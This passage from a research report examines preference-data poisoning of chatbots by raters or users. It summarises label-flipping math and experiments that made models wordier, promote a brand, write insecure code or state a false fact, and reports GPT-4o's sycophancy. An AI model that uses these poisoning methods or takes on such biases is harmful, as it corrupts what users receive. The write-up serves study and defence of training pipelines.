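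Money could also motivate a more deliberate attack. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products could pay raters to prefer answers that mention them. Spammers have manipulated email filters in a comparable way, as described below. For chatbot training, commercial promotion is so far more a plausible motive than a documented one.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who, on principle, hope to make AI models useless by corrupting their training data. An activist who took a rating job would have a more direct way to corrupt a model than one who posts misleading text online and waits for a developer to collect it. That gives some reason to expect ideological sabotage by raters, but it doesn't show that any activist has tried it.

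Raters also have considerable grievances. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. The workers earned a median of $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. The union helped conduct the survey and campaigns on these issues, and 160 people may not represent the whole workforce. But other accounts describe similar conditions. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, for example, reports accusations of underpayment and wage theft against the outsourcing companies that manage AI work.

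Jobs can also end abruptly. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, turned to AI training when television work became scarce. In an essay that Longreads (2026) recommended and excerpted, she writes that she was hired for and then dropped from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor, a data vendor, says in a response included in the essay that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

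Data labellers have begun to organise. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) visited Kenya's Data Labelers Association, whose members often earn only a few dollars a day. Michael Geoffrey Asia, its secretary general, used to label pornography for eight hours a day, then work a second job posing as a chatbot in sexual conversations. He and other data labellers developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. The association wants better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements.

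None of this is evidence that aggrieved raters corrupt their labels. Organised workers have a reason not to, because sabotage would undermine their case for better treatment, which depends on the value of their work. The Communications Workers of America, for example, argues that companies would get safer and better AI systems if they treated data workers as skilled.

Poor conditions lead more directly to haste and guesswork. More than half of the surveyed workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. One of Google's raters described having to finish dozens of tasks a day within 10 minutes each. Someone in that position may choose the wrong answer many times a week without intending to harm the model.

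### Documented incidents

The clearest case of user ratings contributing to a visible problem in a major chatbot did not involve an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

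OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together. It believed that these changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The harm was unintended, and users had probably just clicked on what they liked. But the case shows that feedback buttons can affect the behaviour of a widely used model, which is what an attacker would need.

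The contractors who lost their jobs for using AI are cases of carelessness. Cox found several people who had worked on OpenAI's models through vendors and had let a chatbot do tasks that were supposed to reflect human judgement. One contractor told him that this happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another described needing "a little boost" and later received a termination letter citing problems with the work's authenticity. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, replied that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. The section on quality checks covers how reviewers recognise AI-written work.

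The raters who used chatbots knowingly broke the rules, and some arguably defrauded their employers. They count as "careless" here because they wanted to save effort and had no particular behaviour in mind for the model to learn. Their shortcut may do more damage than the scattered errors people make when they rush, because many raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to repeat its mistakes and preferences.

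Reports in 2025 also described low-quality and fraudulent work at Scale AI, another large vendor. People who submit worthless answers for the pay are cheating the vendor, but they may not care what the model learns.

Honest mistakes can also look like an attack. In Anthropic's harmlessness task, workers had to choose the *more* harmful response, and Anthropic treated the other one as better. In the helpfulness task, they chose the better response. Anthropic often invited workers on the harmlessness task to switch to the helpfulness task, because the harmlessness task could be upsetting. A worker who switched but kept choosing the worse response out of habit would have reversed one label after another.

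Deliberate abuse has a longer history outside chatbot training. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or as legitimate. Google has described several large campaigns around the end of 2017 in which spammers reported large amounts of spam as legitimate, hoping the filter would let more through. The spammers did this for money, and it was malicious labelling in the strict sense because they chose false labels to change what a model learned. These campaigns are a good precedent for attacks through feedback buttons, although a spam filter learns a much simpler distinction than a chatbot does.

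Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous case but fits less well, because users attacked it by talking to it rather than by rating it. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after malicious users got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat a phrase, which requires no training.

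In the case closest to this report's subject, an anonymous contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training. At other times they paid no attention and chose at random. If the account is true, the same person was malicious on some tasks and careless on others, which would make their labels very difficult to sort afterwards.

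The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That is probably right for sabotage this crude. Suppose that raters prefer the better of two answers 73% of the time, and that someone who supplies 1% of the labels always picks the worse one. The recorded preference for the better answer falls only to about 72.3%, or to about 72.8% if that person chooses at random. A more patient saboteur would give false labels only on a single subject, where they would make up a larger share of the labels.

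### Has a paid rater ever poisoned a major model?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case. Cox's contractor admitted to trying, but nobody has identified an affected model or measured an effect.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the channel hasn't been abused. For the public to hear of a case, a company would first have to notice the damage, which is hard if it is a backdoor. The company would then have to trace the damage to particular labels and show that the rater caused it deliberately. Honest raters disagree so often that a few hundred strange choices would hardly prove intent. A vendor that became suspicious could remove the rater for poor quality without ever determining whether the choices were deliberate.

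Finally, someone would have to tell outsiders. Neither the developer nor the vendor has much reason to disclose that a contractor corrupted a product, and contractors often aren't free to talk. Cox's sources spoke anonymously because they didn't have permission to speak to the press. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the more general point that outsiders can't check whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its raters received, because the industry keeps its training closed.

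The lack of publicly reported cases makes widespread, crude and effective sabotage unlikely. If large numbers of raters were reversing their labels indiscriminately, reward models would predict held-out human choices badly and the resulting chatbots would be noticeably worse. Developers would want to fix this, and competitors would be glad to point it out. But a single rater who corrupted a few hundred labels about one subject, or who planted a trigger and never used it in public, could have escaped notice.

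## Why can a few chosen flips outweigh many random ones?

Honest raters disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons, so a preference dataset already contains many labels that another rater would have reversed. These labels do limited damage because they mostly push the model in different directions. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can make the false labels all push the model in the same direction, which does much more damage.

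### Flipped labels in classification

Researchers first studied this problem in classifiers such as spam filters. Much of the early work concerned the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes of examples with a boundary placed to leave as wide a gap as possible on either side. An SVM tolerates a few examples on the wrong side of the boundary, but *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert the classifier.

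A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared chosen flips with random ones in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*. In one test, they trained SVMs on 100 artificial data points. With correct labels, an SVM that could draw a curved boundary misclassified 3.2% of new points. Flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error rate. Flipping 20 labels picked by a search program that accounted for how the flips would change the trained SVM raised it to 32.4%.

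Xiao and colleagues also tried two simpler rules. One flips the labels of borderline examples, to imitate a careless rater who gets hard cases wrong, and the other flips the labels of the clearest examples, to imitate a malicious rater. They then counted how many flips it took to make the SVM no better than chance on ten real datasets. The table shows the averages over the ten datasets, with 200 training examples in each.

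| Choice of flips | Share needed, straight boundary | Share needed, curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline examples | 71% | 63% |
| Random | 42% | 27% |
| Clearest examples | 28% | 17% |
| Search program | 27% | 11% |

Mistakes on borderline examples did the least harm. This is mildly reassuring about careless raters, although someone who clicks without reading will make errors more like those in the random row. On a straight boundary, the search program did barely more harm on average than mislabelling the clearest cases.

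The search program needed between two fifths and two thirds as many flips as random flipping did. That advantage is smaller than the artificial example suggests, probably because the aim here was to wreck the classifier completely, which random flips do fairly well. If a share $p$ of the labels flips at random, the correct labels still outnumber the false ones by $1-2p$ of the total. At 20% this margin is 60% of the data, which still supports roughly the original boundary, and at 50% the margin falls to zero. Chosen flips have their greatest advantage when the attacker wants to move the boundary to a particular place.

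Defences against random errors may therefore fail against chosen ones. Biggio and colleagues had proposed correcting the SVM's table of similarities between examples to make the SVM more robust. When Xiao and colleagues tested the corrected SVM, it withstood random flips, but the flips chosen by the search program were still very harmful.

### Each flip adds a fixed push

A similar analysis works for preference pairs. As the first section showed, reversing a label raises the loss by exactly the score gap between the two answers. But training updates depend on the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as the gap changes, rather than on its size.

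Suppose the better answer in a pair scores 1 point higher than the other. With the correct label, the loss has a slope of −0.27, so a wider gap would lower the loss and training gently widens it. With the reversed label, the slope is +0.73 and training narrows the gap. The flip changes the slope by 1, as it does at a gap of 3, where the slope goes from −0.05 to +0.95.

Flipping a label changes the pull on the model by the same total amount at every gap $z$. A correct label pulls with strength $1-\sigma(z)$, and a reversed label pulls the other way with strength $\sigma(z)$. A flip removes the correct pull and adds the false one, so the total change is always 1. The better the model has learned the pair, the less of that change comes from removing the correct pull and the more comes from adding the false one.

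Yang and colleagues proved the general version for DPO with a log-linear policy. Such a policy describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features $\psi(x,y)$, and makes an answer's probability proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}$. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. Flipping the label on a pair then changes the gradient, which is the list of slopes for all the weights, by

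$$v = \beta\,\big(\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the rater originally preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\beta$ is DPO's strength parameter. The weights $\theta$ don't appear in this formula, so the shift is the same at the start of training, in the middle and at the end.

Suppose answers have two features, length and caution, and the preferred answer scores 0.2 higher on length and 0.5 higher on caution. With $\beta=0.1$, a flip adds 0.02 to the slope for length and 0.05 to the slope for caution. Training moves against the slope, so the flip pushes the policy towards shorter and less cautious answers. Because the shift is fixed, an attacker can calculate it before training and add up the effects of many flips.

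If 100 flips each shift the gradient by 1 in the same direction, the total push is 100. If their directions are random, most of the push cancels and the total is typically about 10, the square root of 100. That remaining push also points in a random direction. With 768 features, as in one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the part of it along any one direction the attacker cares about would typically be below 0.4.

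Errors that honest raters share, such as favoring longer answers, add up in the same way as an attacker's flips.

Random flips of real labels are slightly more harmful than random directions, because they also weaken whatever most raters agreed on. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern medicines, and raters prefer the more cautious answer in 73% of those. If the model has a separate feature for caution about medicines, it will fit the 1,000 labels by predicting the cautious choice with a probability of 73%.

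An attacker who flips 100 of the 730 cautious choices leaves 630, and the prediction falls to 63%. If 100 flips fall at random across the whole dataset, only about one hits a medicine comparison, and the prediction hardly changes. Lowering it to 63% with random flips would take nearly 22,000 of them, which is about 22% of all the labels and about 220 times as many flips as the attacker needed.

Most of that advantage comes from concentrating the flips on 1% of the data. Within the medicine comparisons, a chosen flip is only about twice as effective as a random one, because some random flips turn an incautious choice into a cautious one. The separate feature also makes the attack look easier than it would be. In a real model, honest labels about diets or surgery would also affect caution about medicines, and would counteract the attack.

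### How many flips an attack needs

Yang and colleagues used the fixed shift to calculate a minimum number of flips. Let $\theta^\dagger$ be the weights the attacker wants the trained policy to have. Training on the clean data wouldn't normally stop there, because the clean DPO loss still has a nonzero gradient, $g^\dagger$, at $\theta^\dagger$. To make training stop at $\theta^\dagger$, the flips have to cancel $g^\dagger$.

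One flip can cancel only so much. Yang and colleagues assume that every feature list, treated as a vector, has a length of at most 1. The features of two answers can then differ by at most 2, and a single flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. If $\mathcal F$ is the set of flipped pairs, the number of flips must satisfy

$$|\mathcal F| \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon}{2\beta}.$$

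Here $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of pairs in the set, $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ is the length of the vector $g^\dagger$, and $\varepsilon$ is the leftover pull that the attacker will tolerate, which is 0 for an exact attack. If $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, an exact attack takes at least 100 flips, and an attack with $\varepsilon=2$ takes at least 90.

Under the formula, a developer who halves $\beta$ doubles the attacker's work only if $g^\dagger$ stays the same. It generally won't, because $\beta$ also scales the pull of the honest labels.

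An attack will usually need more flips than this minimum, which treats every flip as having full strength and pointing in exactly the right direction. A second result takes account of direction. If no flip shifts the gradient by more than $B$, and $\mu$ measures how closely the two most similar shifts line up (0 for perpendicular, 1 for parallel), then $K$ flips can push by at most

$$B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}.$$

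With $B=1$ and 100 flips, the cap is 10 when $\mu=0$ and 100 when $\mu=1$. In samples of 401 pairs from the public Stanford Human Preferences dataset, Yang and colleagues measured a $\mu$ of 0.81 for a random sample and 0.26 for one selected for variety. Those values would cap the push of 100 flips at about 90 and 52. No choice of 100 flips can reach a target that needs a bigger push than the cap. However, this guarantee covers one target at a time, and a defender rarely knows what the attacker wants.

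Even when the attacker can make enough flips, the dataset may not contain the right pairs. The shifts from the chosen pairs have to add up to the required push for hundreds of features at the same time, and the attacker can use each pair only once.

Yang and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Checking every combination is impractical even for small datasets. Xiao and colleagues had earlier faced the same difficulty with SVMs. There are more than $7\times10^{30}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and they stopped their exhaustive search after a month.

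The general difficulty of finding the best set of flips gives any particular dataset little protection, because an attacker can settle for a good set. In one test, Yang and colleagues secretly chose seven flips among 50 real preference pairs and calculated the resulting target. Two approximate search methods each recovered all seven in less than a second. But the test guaranteed that a solution existed, and 50 pairs is a tiny dataset.

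### Why redundant data makes attacks cheaper

An attacker who already has a working plan may be able to carry it out with fewer flips. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) worked out how many fewer in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. Their attacker is a rater who can set labels but can't change the prompts or answers.

Suppose an attacker plans to flip pairs A and B, and the dataset also contains a pair C whose shift equals those of A and B combined. Flipping C alone has the same effect on training. If two planned flips cancel each other, the attacker can leave both out.

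Kusaka and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation for a reward model with $n$ fixed features, trained on $N$ pairs. They write the original labels as a list of probabilities $p_O$ and the labels under the attacker's plan as $p_A$. The cheapest equivalent change $\zeta$ is the solution to

$$\min_{\zeta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}|\zeta_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi(p_A-p_O),\qquad 0\le p_O+\zeta\le 1.$$

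Each column of $\Phi$ holds the feature differences for one pair. The equation requires the new change to give each of the $n$ features the same total push as the old one, and the last condition keeps every label between 0 and 1.

The attacker has to match $n$ totals, one per feature, and can use $N$ labels to do it, one per pair. If the dataset has many more pairs than the model has features, many sets of labels produce exactly the same reward model, and the attacker can choose the one that needs the fewest flips. In tests on artificial data, this reduced the number of flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

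Choosing the best labels to flip for DPO is NP-hard. Kusaka and colleagues use a version of the problem that a standard solver can handle easily, in which a label can change by a fraction, as if the attacker could alter the probability that raters prefer an answer. Real labels are binary, so the attacker must round the solution, which makes the attack less accurate.

The analysis also gives a minimum cost. Let $\delta$ be the part of the planned label change that affects the fitted model, after removing everything that cancels out. The total change can't be smaller than

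$$\frac{\sum_i \delta_i^2}{\max_i|\delta_i|}.$$

If $\delta$ spreads evenly over 50 pairs at 0.2 each, for example, the minimum is 10 full flips.

Kusaka and colleagues tried the method on an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a chatbot's answers longer. It cut the number of flips by 20–30% on Anthropic's public preference data, which has about 161,000 pairs, and by 8–13% on a safety dataset of about 74,000 pairs. It did not reduce the number on a third dataset, which had about 3,000 training pairs, fewer than the number of features in the models.

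On the Anthropic data, the original attack made one model's answers 55% longer, but the version with fewer flips made them only 27% longer. For the other two models, most of the effect remained. The method therefore lets an attacker flip somewhat fewer labels, but even with the largest reduction, the attacker must still flip about 3.5% of them.

A richer set of features makes the attacker's task harder, or at least no easier, because the attacker has more totals to match. That holds if the features stay fixed and the richer set can express everything the poorer one could. This does not show that bigger language models are safer, since training usually changes their features too.

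### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

In the medicine example, an attacker who could only add new comparisons of the same kind would need 159 false ones to lower the prediction from 73% to 63%, compared with 100 flips. A flip removes an honest label as well as adding a false one, whereas an added comparison leaves all the honest labels in place. With 10,000 medicine comparisons instead of 1,000, the attacker would need about 1,590 additions or 1,000 flips.

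Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied injection more generally in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. For both DPO and RLHF with a reward model, they calculated how many added pairs are enough to bring the trained policy close to one the attacker has chosen. In both cases, the number grows in proportion to the size of the existing dataset.

Yang and colleagues describe this as showing that an attacker *needs* to add that many pairs. Strictly, Nika and colleagues proved that an attack of that size would succeed, and a cleverer one might be smaller. They did derive a minimum for DPO, but the formula subtracts the number of existing pairs:

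$$\text{added pairs}\;\ge\; 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\rVert-\sqrt{\varepsilon'}\big)^2\right\rceil-\bar n.$$

Here $\theta_\mu$ is the reference model's weights, $\lambda$ is the strength of an extra penalty for moving away from them, $\varepsilon'$ is the attacker's tolerance, $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28, and $\bar n$ is the number of existing pairs. If the first term is 10,000 and the dataset already has 160,000 pairs, the minimum is below zero, so it doesn't rule out an attack of any size. The theory therefore doesn't show that poisoning a large dataset by injection always takes many pairs, though the medicine example shows that it can.

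Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO resists injection better than RLHF as the attacker's target gets further from the reference model. This comparison relies on the same minimum, so it is informative only when the target is very distant or the dataset is small. They consider this condition mild because attackers usually want something very different from the reference model, but it seems less mild for a dataset with more than 100,000 pairs.

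More honest data helps only if it relates to the attacker's target. Another 100,000 comparisons about cooking would do little to protect the model's advice on medicines. A secret trigger is an extreme case, because honest raters never use it and so never provide a label that directly contradicts the backdoor.

### What the results assume

All these results describe models much simpler than a chatbot. With log-linear policies and fixed features, the training loss has a single lowest point, so an attacker who knows the labels can calculate where training will end. A neural network learns its features during training, and its loss can have many low points.

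Yang and colleagues show that part of the central result holds for any policy trained with DPO, including neural networks. A flip changes the gradient by exactly $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' own gradients at every point in training, but this shift now depends on the current weights. An attacker could calculate the flips that would hold the policy at the target if it got there, without knowing whether training would reach it. For a linear reward model the shift is constant again, but the policy is then trained against that model in a separate stage of reinforcement learning.

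Kusaka and colleagues considered reward models whose features change during training. In the worst case for the developer, the attacker would have to match only one total instead of thousands, and the attack could need far fewer flips. They regard this case as too pessimistic to be realistic. Their tests trained whole language models, and the attacks with fewer flips kept at least part of their effect, so the attacks don't seem to require fixed features. Nika and colleagues say it is unclear whether their injection attacks would be feasible for more general models.

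The attackers in these papers also know and control more than a contractor usually would. Yang and colleagues' attacker has the whole dataset and the model's features, and may flip any label. Nika and colleagues' attacker can also write a pair with any feature difference the attack needs. A contractor sees only the tasks on their own screen, and usually knows neither the other raters' labels nor the model. Such a rater can't do better than these attackers, so the minimum numbers of flips still apply within these simple models. Finding out how close a real rater could come to those minimums takes experiments on language models, which the next two sections describe.

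## What can poisoned preferences do without a secret trigger?

The easiest effect to test is a habit every user would notice, such as writing longer answers. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to train this habit into a model by flipping preference labels. They chose length because developers usually charge for a model's output by the token, so longer answers cost users more. Length also has little to do with safety, so they could test whether an attacker can add a new goal without undermining the developer's own.

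### A wordier chatbot

The RankPoison attack selects which preference labels to flip in three steps. It starts with the pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer, because flipping those labels rewards length. It then drops pairs whose answers get very different scores from a reward model trained on clean data. The labels recorded which answer was less harmful, so a small gap in scores suggests that both answers are about equally safe and that a flip will teach the model little about harm. Among the remaining pairs, it flips those with the greatest difference in length.

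The attacker can't change any text but can search the whole dataset and flip any label in it.

Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, or roughly 16,500, in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it with PPO to train LLaMA-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Measure | Clean labels | Random flips | RankPoison |
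|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57% | 73% |
| Answers that a moderation model classed as harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |

The chosen flips added about twice as much length as the random ones and did less damage to safety. A developer who checked only the reward model's accuracy would have seen it fall by one percentage point. The comparison probably understates the benefit of choosing which pairs to flip, because even the "random" flips came only from pairs in which the shorter answer had won. Flips drawn at random from the whole dataset would have lengthened answers much less.

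Dropping the pairs with large score gaps made the attack weaker but harder to notice. When Wang and colleagues skipped that step, answers averaged 116 tokens, but 16.7% were harmful. The step doesn't require access to the developer's reward model. With a public moderation model instead, answers averaged 91 tokens and 8.3% were harmful.

Poisoned preferences can teach a model other habits. Flipping 5% of the labels to favor answers with more exclamation marks raised the frequency of exclamation marks from 1.7% to 76%.

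LLaMA-7B is far weaker than current models, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a leading model. Later research has mostly reduced the resources the attack needs or made it more precise. As the previous section described, Kusaka and colleagues produced part of the same kind of effect with somewhat fewer flips.

### Promoting a single answer

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker with the narrower goal of raising or lowering the score of one chosen answer. The attacker might want to promote a harmful reply, for example, or demote accurate information about vaccines.

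Their most practical method needs no advanced mathematics. To promote an answer, the attacker swaps the winning and losing labels on the pairs whose losing answer most resembles it. Demoting an answer works the same way, using pairs whose winning answer resembles it.

They tested this on a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, again with LLaMA-7B. They tried to promote the answer that the clean reward model scored lowest, which should be the hardest case. Flipping about 90 labels (0.3%) was enough to make the poisoned reward model rank that answer above essentially all the others. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed.

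They then trained policies with RLHF, using a randomly chosen target answer. A policy trained on clean labels chose that answer less than 1% of the time. This rose to 93% with 1% of the labels flipped, and to 99% with 5% flipped. Each language-model result comes from a single run, because training was expensive.

The 0.3% figure is close to a best case for the attacker. The dataset made the attack much easier because it has relatively few distinct prompts and answers, so many pairs contain near-copies of the target. In video games, where the reward model compared clips of play, attacks that flipped 5% of the labels succeeded less than half the time.

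Wu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could see all the data. When they relaxed this assumption in the video games and simulated robots, the attack's success fell fairly slowly as the attacker saw less of the data. They didn't report the same test for language models, which would have been the most relevant one for a contractor.

A few raters could have flipped enough labels to carry out the attack. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 people labelled PKU-SafeRLHF, so four of them working together could have poisoned nearly 6% of the dataset. Three standard defences, including removing the pairs with the highest loss, did almost nothing to stop the attack on the language model.

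### How repeated selection amplifies a small bias

An attacker who can write new pairs doesn't need to find suitable ones in the dataset. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who adds pairs to a public dataset that developers then download, and who wants the model to mention a particular name favourably or unfavourably, whatever the user asked. They tested six names, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood, in both tones and on two datasets, for a total of 24 attempts.

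Another language model, PaLM 2, wrote the poisoned answers by working the name into existing good answers. In some of the new pairs, the poisoned answer ranked above an answer that raters had rejected. In others, it ranked above a version that mentioned the name in the opposite tone. In a third group, the rejected answer ranked above the version with the opposite tone, to teach the reward model that mentioning the name in the wrong tone is worse than not mentioning it.

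Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 poisoned pairs to the 349,000 in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit, for a poisoning rate of 1%. They added 2,000 to the 44,000 in a subset of Anthropic's public helpfulness data, for a rate of 4.6%. They also used the preferred answers from these datasets for supervised fine-tuning, so the attack reached that stage too.

The poisoned reward models were as accurate on clean comparisons as the unpoisoned ones, at about 72%. But they scored the poisoned answer above the original winning answer 88–90% of the time. The unpoisoned models did so 22% of the time on Anthropic's data and 65% on Reddit's.

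For the last stage, Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-N training instead of PPO. They had the policy, an 11-billion-parameter model, generate 32 answers to each prompt, then trained it on the answer the reward model scored highest. They did this three times.

A small bias can grow very quickly under this procedure. Suppose that a share $p$ of the policy's answers praise Coca Cola, and that the reward model always puts such an answer first. The chance that the selected answer contains the praise is the chance that at least one of the 32 does:

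$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the selected answers contain the praise 28% of the time. If the policy then learned to write it at that rate, nearly every selected answer in the next round would contain it. Growth in the experiments was slower because real reward models are less consistent and policies don't copy perfectly, but one round was still enough to double the frequency in most experiments. If $p$ is zero, it stays at zero, because selection can't amplify something the policy never writes.

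Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the share of answers the attacker wanted kept rising and reached at least 10% after three rounds. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attempts succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, at least 95% of prompts produced praise.

These figures somewhat overstate the practical threat. They describe the answer that the poisoned reward model ranked first, while a user would normally get a single answer without any such ranking. Testers would also quickly notice a chatbot that praised Coca Cola in reply to nearly every question. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive and suggest that an attacker might want to limit the mentions to certain prompts, but they didn't try this.

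Two thresholds separated most successes from failures. Attempts always succeeded when more than 5.3% of the policy's answers already contained the wanted mention after supervised fine-tuning. With one exception, they failed when the reward model preferred the poisoned answer to the original winner less than 82.8% of the time. The exception, an attempt to criticise Coca Cola, got just over the 10% line with a reward model that preferred the poisoned answer 71.4% of the time. Both thresholds come from 24 attempts on one policy model, so other models could easily have different ones.

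Baumgärtner and colleagues tested how much the poisoned reward model mattered by having a clean reward model rank the poisoned policy's answers. In the early rounds, the clean model's top choice was rarely an answer the attacker wanted, even though the policy had written some. It chose many such answers only when most of the available answers mentioned the target. Mentions of the target might therefore never have become common in real training with a clean reward model.

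### When honest raters amplify the bias

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that a clean reward model gives much less protection if the biased answers are also better ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write good answers that mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 rated the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels favoured answers that mentioned "AI" only because those answers were better.

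In one version of the experiment, 45% of the policy's answers mentioned "AI". When the reward model chose the best of 16 answers, the figure was 97%. In a survey, human raters also strongly preferred the biased answers. Brand promotion, sexism and self-preservation became more common in the same way.

Hahm and colleagues then tested four reward models trained without the tampered data. When two answers had similar content, all four scored the one without "AI" higher. Using these models to rank this policy's answers still amplified the word, because the better answers contained it. This doesn't contradict the findings of Baumgärtner and colleagues, whose poisoned answers were rewritten versions of good ones and had no such advantage in quality.

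A contractor who writes example answers could try to exploit this by writing excellent ones that include a product name. Honest raters would then help the attack by preferring those answers. But Hahm and colleagues trained the whole policy to link quality with the bias, which would be much harder for one contractor among many.

Their results also depended heavily on the policy. They used PPO to train two ordinary policies, which lacked the link between quality and bias, against reward models trained on the tampered labels. Mentions of "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one policy and from 11% to 15% in the other, compared with 100% for the tampered policy under PPO.

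*DPOison-VL* (2026) likewise leaves the labels truthful. It attacks models that handle both images and text by making tiny changes to the training images, so even checking every label would not reveal the attack.

### Votes from an ordinary user

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked what a chatbot user who can't edit a dataset or write the model's answers could do with only prompts and votes. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had already suggested that votes can change a chatbot's manner, but Hillel and colleagues wanted to change what the model presents as fact.

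The model has to produce the false statement itself, so the attacker asks for it. Typically, the attacker tells the model to flip a coin and reply that a "wag" is an African animal if it lands heads, or that no such species is known if it lands tails. The attacker then upvotes the heads reply. The coin flip matters because a vote changes little if the model was already certain to give that answer. GPT-5, a much stronger model, also produced the false statement in 43% of trials.

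Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes instead of attacking a live service. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. Their main training method was KTO, which resembles DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad. They then asked the trained model to choose between a true and a false statement about wags, with no mention of a coin. It chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5%. When the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin prompts, the figure was 65%. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

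The model was much less likely to state the falsehood on its own. When Hillel and colleagues asked it open questions about wags or false financial news, it went back to its original answers, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

Getting the model to write insecure code was easier. With 200 poisoned examples, 60% of its programs switched off a check that protects internet connections from eavesdroppers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to move a model towards something it already knows how to do than to replace its knowledge.

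They also found that the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share of the total. In the tests on financial news, a model trained on 100 false votes among 10,000 ordinary ones chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before any poisoning. The ordinary votes were mostly about other subjects, so they protected the model as little as the cooking comparisons in the previous section did.

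The training method made a large difference. Hillel and colleagues report an effect under DPO of only 11% on multiple-choice questions about wags and 5% on open ones. This looks much weaker than the effect under KTO, although they call the two comparable.

One person could cast 200 votes in a day or two. But the coin-flip prompts would look odd to anyone who read them, and the attack would depend on the developer training on votes without much filtering.

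### Why some goals are easier than others

The experiments measure success differently, so the figures below show only roughly which goals were easy.

| Goal | Experiment | Poisoned share | How often the model did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one chosen answer | Wu and colleagues | 1% | 93% |
| Praise a named target | Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1–4.6% | At least 95% in 10 of 12 attempts |
| Write insecure code | Hillel and colleagues | 10% | 60% |
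| Criticise a named target | Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1–4.6% | 3% or less in 5 of 12 attempts |
| State an invented fact unprompted | Hillel and colleagues | 50% | 16% |

Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model already sometimes writes the text the attacker wants. Every model sometimes gives a long answer, but nothing would have led the models to say that wags live in Africa before the poisoning.

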